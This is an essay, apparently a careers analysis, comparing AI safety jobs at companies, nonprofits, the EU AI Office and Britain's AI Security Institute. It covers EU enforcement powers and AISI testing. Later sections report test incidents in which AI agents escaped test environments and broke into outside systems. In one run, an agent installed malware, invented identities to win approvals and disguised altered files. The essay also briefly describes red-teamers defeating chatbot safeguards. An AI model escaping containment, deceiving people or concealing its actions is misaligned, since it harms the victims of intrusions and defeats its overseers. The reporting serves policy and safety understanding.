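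Despite all this, 80,000 Hours's recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks that some jobs in safety research, governance and security at these companies are among the best in the field, but that the great majority of company jobs mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It based its review partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. It rewrote the review in August 2024, and 80000_Hours and Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post that events since the first version had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

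Company staff answer to a commercial employer, which limits how useful their access is. A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can say so, but executives worried about a competitor's launch decide what happens next. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues can lead people to take the risks less seriously for social reasons, and that high pay can keep them in a job they think they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

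Neither a researcher at an AI company nor AISI can order the company to delay a release, so both jobs depend on persuasion. The company researcher can try it earlier and with better information, while the AISI researcher can try it without risking her shares or her promotion. Which job is better depends a great deal on whether the company's leaders listen to their safety team. If they do, the company researcher probably has more influence over the model itself, but if they don't, she has given up her independence for very little.

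Some people will want to start at a company and move to government later. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* notes in its appeal to OpenAI staff that Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance work before she became AISI's Chief Technology Officer. But 80,000 Hours cautions that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of applicants from AI companies, especially those who still own shares. According to the 2020 post, moves between industry and policy would probably be easier in the United States, and maybe in Britain, than in continental Europe, where people regard them with more suspicion. If that is right, starting at a company is a better plan for someone who later wants to work in London than in Brussels.

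### Nonprofits first

Nonprofit staff can publish a finding without a minister's approval and criticise a new policy on the day it comes out. British officials have to carry out their ministers' decisions even when they disagree with them. This difference would matter most if the right policy were one that neither companies nor governments wanted. 80,000 Hours gave the example in 2023 of deliberately slowing or halting the development of more powerful models, and thought that people with strong connections to the companies might find it difficult to conclude that this was right or to argue for it. A civil servant whose government had decided to encourage AI investment could hardly campaign for such a policy either.

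Work outside government also continues when politicians lose interest. Whittlestone wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* in 2025, after the US vice-president told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. She works for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, so a European can take this route without moving to America. She recommends making better arguments to politicians and the public, designing policies that reduce AI risks while genuinely serving other political goals, and preparing plans that a government could use if an incident or a surprising new capability changes its mind.

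Civil servants are badly placed to campaign, and they may struggle to find time for plans their ministers don't want. But they can help design policies that also serve other goals. Whittlestone's example is AISI's monitoring of AI capabilities, which can also help a government with innovation or national security. Her argument for working outside government therefore still leaves much for insiders to do, including recognising a useful plan when there is a chance to act on it.

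The weakest part of the case for nonprofits is the uncertainty about what their work achieves. In 2023 several experts warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of research on AI governance may prove useless. Its guide to federal jobs says that an idea matters only if someone in government decides to act on it, and that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a shortage of ideas. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* calls campaigning careers impactful and often neglected, but says it is often hard for campaigners to measure what they contributed. A nonprofit that tests models avoids some of these problems because its results are useful to companies as well as governments, though it still needs access to the models.

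Nonprofits also depend on their donors. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker it also lists among the top organisations to work for. This doesn't make its advice wrong, and donors may well give researchers more freedom than ministers would. But an applicant who values independence has reason to ask who pays for the work, and whether that funder has ever supported research whose conclusions it disliked.

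Someone who can't decide has a practical reason to begin at a nonprofit. The 2020 post's anonymous author thought it was generally easier to move from research into government or industry than the other way. This was one person's impression, and it probably holds better for someone with strong publications than for a campaigner who has criticised the people she wants to work for. A researcher at GovAI could apply to AISI later, if it is hiring then.

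## What EU rules can make AI companies do

The case for working in Brussels depends on whether companies have to obey the AI Office. The AI Act gives the office strong powers over models on the European market, but by early December 2026 it had publicly used only its mildest power, which is to ask questions. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers tests inside companies, where the most alarming incidents of 2026 began.

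### Which models get the strictest rules

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have to do much more. A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

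A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, it gives 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

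A company has two weeks to notify the AI Office once its model meets the threshold or the company knows that it will. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that companies should know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. The office can therefore learn about a model before it is finished. The company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

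Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions models that reach very many users, and models that become more capable with "scaffolding", the software that lets them use tools and carry out long tasks. The Commission must also revise the threshold when technical progress makes it outdated, so it needs staff who can tell when this happens.

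### From legal duties to company procedures

*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four extra duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

The Code of Practice gives companies a procedure for deciding how many tests are enough and how much risk is too much, which the law doesn't specify. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a framework that sets out how much risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that limit. It has to consider at least four kinds of risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, it sends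 the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. In most cases it also has to bring in outside evaluators.

The Code also specifies what counts as "undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

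Companies still choose their own limits and do most of the testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter from three nonprofits, which complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. Under the Code, companies do at least make written promises that officials can compare with what the companies did.

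OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

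### What the Commission can do to a company

The powers the Commission gained in August 2026 go beyond requesting information. If a company's answers are inadequate, or the scientific panel raises an alarm, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, evaluators can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or other technical means.

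The Commission can also require changes or keep a model off the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article also lets the Commission ask companies to comply with the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't mention the four extra duties in Article 55.

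The gap may not matter much, because the Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55. But the clearest route to ordering a safety fix starts with an evaluation, so the AI Office will struggle to order one if it can't evaluate frontier models well, however good its lawyers are.

Many cases may end in a negotiated settlement. The office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before demanding changes, and the Commission can make the company's promises legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour and avoid a formal finding against them.

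The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024, so on that figure the maximum would be:

0.03 × $350 billion = $10.5 billion

Christoph's estimate for Alphabet is more than €9 billion. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is higher, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover.

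Companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model can be fined up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking the safety rules, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% in these two cases, which appears to be a mistake.

Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). This extra time matters little for frontier AI, where companies replace their best models within months.

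### Do companies follow EU rules elsewhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. She calls the effect de facto when companies follow the rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and de jure when other governments copy the rules. Companies that already comply sometimes lobby their home governments to copy the rules, so that their domestic rivals face them too.

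Bradford gave five conditions for the de facto Brussels effect. The EU must have a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as European consumers, and companies must find it hard or expensive to make a separate product for Europe. The AI Act is strict and the market is large, but the regulator's capability depends partly on whom the AI Office can hire.

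Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to AI in their 2022 report *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. A company that stays in Europe will tend to make one global product if:

cost of following EU rules outside Europe < cost of a separate European version

A company can also leave Europe, and will have an incentive to if both costs are large compared with its European profits. The routes they described to the de jure form overlap with Aird's, but they added that other governments might accept EU standards as a condition of trade.

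The de facto effect of EU rules on what companies do elsewhere varies by duty. It should be strong for testing and security, because companies train one frontier model for the whole world, and training a second would be hugely expensive. If a company tests whether that model can help someone make biological weapons in order to comply with EU rules, it has the result for every other country at no extra cost. Securing the model's weights against theft also protects them for everyone.

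Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, and the Code draws on them, so the EU can take only part of the credit for companies' global safety processes. The Code probably changes more at companies that had done little about safety, and it may make it harder for the others to abandon their promises quietly.

Companies can withhold a model from one region much more easily than they can make a separate version for it. Meta's licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, didn't give companies based in the EU or people living there the right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This shows that a large developer will keep a model from Europeans if it dislikes the legal risk. It isn't clear evidence about the AI Act's safety rules, because Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about the use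 of personal data for training.

In 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The delay is even weaker evidence of a company avoiding EU law, because Anthropic was limiting access to a model with dangerous hacking abilities. But both cases point to a problem for regulators, which is that keeping a model out of Europe doesn't protect Europeans from a pandemic or cyberattack that someone starts with it elsewhere.

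The evidence for the de jure form, in which other governments copy EU rules, is mixed. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act. These duties are much like the EU's, but California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and limited penalties to $1 million per violation, about one ten-thousandth of the maximum calculated above for Alphabet. The American laws also build on what companies were already doing, so the resemblance doesn't prove that either state copied the EU.

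If more states pass such laws, companies will have even less reason to run a separate European process. But an official in Brussels will also make less difference, because companies would have to do much of the same work even without the AI Act. For now, the EU mainly adds larger fines and the power to inspect a model or remove it from the market.

### Training and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The incidents at both companies happened during tests, not in products offered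 to the public.

The argument that the Act doesn't apply is based on its scope. The Act regulates models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) also exempts these activities from the Act entirely, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

The opposing argument relies on several parts of the same law. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. The duty to notify the AI Office can begin during training. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts some models that a company uses only internally but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital can help a court interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. The research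 exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI could reply that it had meant to run a sealed test.

Commission officials have given different accounts of when the rules apply. Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said that they cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

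Under the narrower view, the Commission could act only after an escape, even if an official had already seen that a test environment was badly sealed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a more useful theory from people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The breach of the rules would then be the poor risk assessment, which comes before any harm.

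The Commission's position is probably strongest if a company already offered the same model in Europe, since the company could hardly claim that the model was still at the research stage. It is weaker for an unreleased model, though the company would still have to deal with the risks of its development by the time the model went on sale. It is weakest for a model that a company never intends to sell in Europe and uses only to speed up its own research. The AI Office might hear very little about such a model, yet some of the most serious worries about loss of control are about this use.

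Only the EU's courts can settle whether its rules cover unreleased models, and a case could take years. This uncertainty is a drawback of working at the AI Office for an engineer who thinks the greatest danger lies in what companies do with those models. AISI has no legal power over them, but it can ask to test one without proving that it is on the market.

### What the AI Office has done so far

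The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and another group of about 20 received copyright questions. Mondaq puts the copyright group at more than 30 companies. The safety questions included how companies monitor their models after release.

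The letters may have been less forceful than the headlines suggested. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the letters to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does, and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model providers as legally binding, but says that for AI systems built on the models, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers falsely. A formal decision is stricter. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request about a model, so a developer that ignored its letter would have taken a risk, though it is unclear how large.

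OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the Commission documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Office sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

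In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Reporting deadlines are of little use when a company hasn't noticed an incident, so the office also needs people who can judge whether a company's monitoring would catch one.

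The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under these rules or ordered any model off the market.

The European Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At the same pace, a case against OpenAI that opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine in early 2029. Companies might change their behaviour much sooner. Christoph argues that platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission ask for information and publish preliminary findings, although it imposed no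 fines in the first year.

The Commission had a larger and more experienced team for the Digital Services Act. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the number in the safety unit in 2026. The AI Office also supervises some AI systems built on those models, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained its underlying model, so the office's few specialists can't spend all their time on frontier risks.

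Outside experts provide some help. The scientific panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises the office on testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But a part-time panel can't replace staff who know a company's models and follow them from release to release.

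AI companies have a mixed record of giving EU bodies access to their newest models. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic was under pressure to share Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the office would make sure it got access to Mythos after August if it needed it. ENISA got access in September, which was progress, but it helps Europe defend its computer systems and doesn't enforce the AI Act.

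The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, and says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any frontier model by early December, while AISI had tested several before their release.

### What AI Office staff decide

The Commission makes the formal decisions to fine a company or restrict a model, so an engineer who joined the safety unit wouldn't make them herself. Senior officials, the Commission's lawyers and its political leaders would all have a say, and they would have to consider how the US government would react. The engineer would have influence earlier, when deciding what to ask the company and whether its answers were good enough.

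Much of this work is about outside testing, which Virkkunen calls an obligation under the AI Act, although Article 55 doesn't specify who has to do the testing. Under the Code, companies should use outside evaluators in most cases, and the AI Office sent them guidance on outside evaluation with its August requests. Staff therefore have to judge whether an evaluator was independent and had enough time and access. If they accept a week of testing through a restricted connection, other companies will probably offer the same, whereas insisting on a month with the safeguards switched off could change how the whole industry tests its models.

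Staff also choose which problems to pursue, because 37 people can't investigate everything. A whistleblower's tip might point to a hidden incident or to a minor fault in the paperwork. When a company's reply is vague, staff can recommend another letter, a dialogue or an evaluation. An evaluation would produce the best evidence, but it could occupy the unit's few model testers for months and would embarrass the office if the company's engineers found mistakes in it.

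Technical staff also matter in the legal dispute over testing. To argue that an escape in California affected the European market, the Commission needs to know which model escaped, whether Europeans could already use a version of it, and which computers it reached. Lawyers will write the argument, but they will need someone who can read the logs and notice if a company has left something out.

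## Whether British testing changes what companies and governments do

Unlike the AI Office, AISI can't demand access to a model, order a developer to fix it or fine anyone. Its tests matter only if a developer or a government chooses to act on them. There is good public evidence that AISI finds dangers in frontier models, and some evidence that developers then repair their safeguards. It is much harder to find a case where a British test changed whether or when a company released a model.

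### From a test to a decision

The AI Security Institute (AISI) needs a developer's permission to test a model before release. It has voluntary agreements with the major developers to see their models at that stage, The Indian Express reports, and it has announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. But public accounts seldom include how long the testers had with a model, or whether they saw the version that the company later sold. Testers who have two days with an early version could easily miss a weakness that they would find if they had a month with the final one.

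The testers then try to get the model to do harmful things. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, they remove many of the restrictions that ordinary users face and set the model complex tasks, such as finding flaws in software. They want to know how the model could help a criminal who got round its safeguards, so their results don't describe what most customers will see. This step is fairly well documented. AISI publishes its testing software and research on its tests, and other evaluators can repeat some of the work once a model is on sale.

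AISI next reports its findings privately to the developer, and from then on outsiders depend heavily on what the two choose to disclose. They have good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account of an unfixed security hole would help attackers. The developer then decides whether to repair the weakness, monitor users more closely, restrict the model to selected customers or release it unchanged.

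Some findings also go to the government. AISI works with the British security agencies, and Jade Leung, its vice-chair, is also security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office. Testers therefore have a short route to the officials drawing up the national AI strategy. Outsiders learn about this route when a minister quotes AISI in public, but not how often ministers read a warning and do nothing.

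### Mythos and the simulated network attack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and said it wouldn't offer the model to the public because it feared Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May New York Times report in The Indian Express.

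In one test, AISI had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later evaluation, it succeeded in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to show how much the model had improved. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would produce a gap of three or more between two sets of ten attempts about a quarter of the time. But even the lower rate is alarming, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

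1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

At a success rate of 60%, the same calculation gives 99%. Real networks may be harder to attack than simulated ones, and AISI said it was unclear how well these abilities would work against them.

AISI follows the trend with a separate set of tasks, which it ranks by how long a human expert would need for each. A model has to succeed 80% of the time before AISI counts it as able to do tasks of a given length. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The difference is large over a year:

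2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, though AISI didn't know whether this was the start of a faster trend. The tests were also becoming too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and when AISI lifted its cap on how much text a model could process, success rates were too high to calculate the models' limit. An engineer who joined AISI to work on cybersecurity might therefore spend much of her first year building harder tests.

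Anthropic had decided to restrict Mythos before AISI published anything. AISI may have told the company something useful in private before then, but nothing public suggests that the test led to the restriction. The test gave other people a second opinion from a body with no product to sell, and security experts cited AISI's findings widely. A government had some reason to doubt Anthropic's account, because the company benefits commercially when its models look powerful.

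### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents in several AISI test runs took actions online that nobody had asked for. Eastern Eye describes a run in which an agent using Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then altered files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the run after about an hour. AISI said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without explicit prompting.

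In the network attack test, AISI asked for an attack and measured how well the model could carry one out. In July, by contrast, the model added the worrying behaviour to its task without being asked. A few runs can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, especially if the testers had removed some of the usual restrictions.

British officials responded quickly to the recent incidents in AI evaluations. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called them a serious reminder of the risks. In the *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations*, he said that developers and users needed real-time oversight because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. His advice also applies to AISI, because its own agents were among those acting online.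 In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI and the NCSC would work with a government department on ways to contain such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

It is hard to say how much of this response came from AISI's runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, and in September the Australian government disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a health data portal. Incidents with real victims probably worried ministers more than a test the researchers had stopped. The October announcement also committed developers to very little. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that it contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

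### Repairs to safeguards

British testing most clearly affects companies' safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Xander Davies leads a team at AISI that tries to defeat these safeguards. In spring 2026, his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The New York Times watched AISI's testers use automated questioning to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The newspaper didn't name the model, for safety reasons.

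Davies says that after the team shares its results, companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", and strengthen their systems. He is in a good position to know, and companies have an interest in fixing weaknesses that someone else might find. Citing a government annual report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment tests.

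But a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how much safer the models became. A better measure would be how long the same team needs to break a safeguard before and after a repair. If a safeguard that took six hours to break took sixty after the repair, an attacker would need ten times the effort, but if it took seven, the company would have fixed one vulnerability and left others much like it. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which shows that the team is clearly good at its job but also that the repairs haven't yet produced a model it can't break.

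Repairs of this kind are also fairly easy for the company. It can often add a filter without delaying a launch, so its willingness to do so is little evidence of how it would respond if AISI's results showed the need for a six-month delay.

### Decisions to delay or cancel a model

Companies did make some expensive decisions about safety in autumn 2026, but attributed them to their own findings or judgement. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. In September OpenAI had also paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after an internal model got onto the internet without permission.

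On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on better ones (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). The British government probably didn't cause the delay. Burnham had pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the risks in a phone call two days earlier, but Amodei described the delay as proactive, and a company would rarely change its training schedule over a weekend because of one call.

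The public record may understate AISI's part in such decisions, because companies like to take credit for their own caution and much of the influence that Irving reports is confidential. On the evidence available, though, AISI does more to improve the safeguards on models that companies have already decided to sell than to change what they sell. Engineers who want to make models harder to misuse therefore have good reason to join, but those who hope to stop a dangerous release would be relying on influence that outsiders cannot confirm.

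### What ministers do with the evidence

AISI's influence on ministers is easier to see. The best example is the letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, which Burnham quoted to MPs in November 2026 and asked AISI to publish. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

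The letter drew on three years of AISI's research, but much of its evidence about self-improvement came from the companies. According to Inc. Russia's summary, for instance, OpenAI's researchers each oversaw AI agents doing almost six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI's directors acknowledged that many of these statistics were the developers' own estimates. They also listed reasons progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data.

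Burnham could have read some of these figures in the companies' own publications, but he had more reason to trust them after AISI's experts had compared them with their own research and told him how uncertain the figures were. This work is valuable to a government, and it depends more on judgement and ministers' trust than on early access to any particular model. But if a company's internal figures are wrong, AISI may pass the error on to the Prime Minister.

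Prime Minister Burnham responded to AISI's warning mainly with words and plans. Besides promoting his Manchester compact, he set up a cabinet committee on AI and asked companies to be transparent, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. By early December, no developer had a new legal duty because of the warning.

### How AISI lost access to some models

The trouble over access began with American export controls. In June 2026 an Amazon researcher found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's new models, and Amazon's chief executive told US officials. The Department of Commerce then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all users, including Americans, but pointed out that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months. About two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations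 use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

By August the Trump administration was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). That month the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access would mean, according to a Russian-language summary of the newspaper's reporting (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*).

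Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved American organisations only, and AISI didn't get access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The timing was bad because Mythos models had shown some of the most worrying behaviour AISI had seen only weeks before. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

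In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology, AISI's director Henry de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the launch that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). He said AISI's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which is a weaker claim than saying it tests every leading model. Testing a range is reasonable if rival companies' models are much alike, but a test of Astra can't reveal a weakness that only Mythos 5.1 has.

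On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). AISI had tested Astra a few weeks earlier, which is hard to explain if the policy covered every model and made AISI wait for US testing. Perhaps Astra had already passed its American review, or officials had applied the policy unevenly.

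A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The report came out while Burnham was at the UN General Assembly in New York, arguing that AISI should play a leading role in AI regulation and safety. The British government said publicly only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine later wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" access, but Politico had reported a request.

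On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which fits the time from Politico's report to the day before Narayan's statement. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched six weeks before he spoke. The only model Narayan named belongs to Google, which wasn't a target of the reported request, so his statement doesn't establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but said that a country using other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

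### What the episode shows about testing by permission

Before September 2026, AISI's obvious weakness was that a company might stop cooperating. The episode showed that the US government could also interrupt the arrangement, even when the companies were willing. Anthropic seems to have gone along with a request from the US government, which had used export controls against the company three months earlier. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to comply, and AISI had no comparable threat to make.

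The contrast between June and September is uncomfortable for AISI. In June, one researcher at Amazon found a weakness, and soon afterwards a government with legal power forced a leading model off the market. AISI has found weaknesses in every model it has tested, but the British government can only ask for a response. If Anthropic was right that older models had the same problem, the June action was also a crude use of legal power, and AISI might well have given the officials better advice than they had.

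The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British policy. But even if Britain had those powers, a company facing a British demand for access and an American ban on giving it would have to disobey one of the two governments.

Even perfect pre-release access would come too late for some dangers. AISI's directors told Burnham that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before launch, and that some of these models may never go on sale. To test them sooner, AISI would again need the company's permission and perhaps the US government's.

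The quick return of access is some evidence that American officials or companies value AISI's work. Narayan credited the conversations between the two governments, but nobody has publicly explained why Washington changed its position. That makes it hard to predict what would happen next time. An engineer considering a job at AISI should expect occasional interruptions and ask how much of her team's work could continue during one.

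### Work that needs no special access

Two articles in the following weeks discussed whether AISI should change. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a report for The House magazine, credited it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments. But she described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder, and the headline raised the question of whether it was still fit for purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called AISI highly effective but argued that it could no longer take privileged access for granted and faced growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. They want it to rely less on pre-release tests.

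AISI already does much of its work without needing developers' cooperation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI has compared the hacking abilities of leading ones with those of closed models from American companies. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

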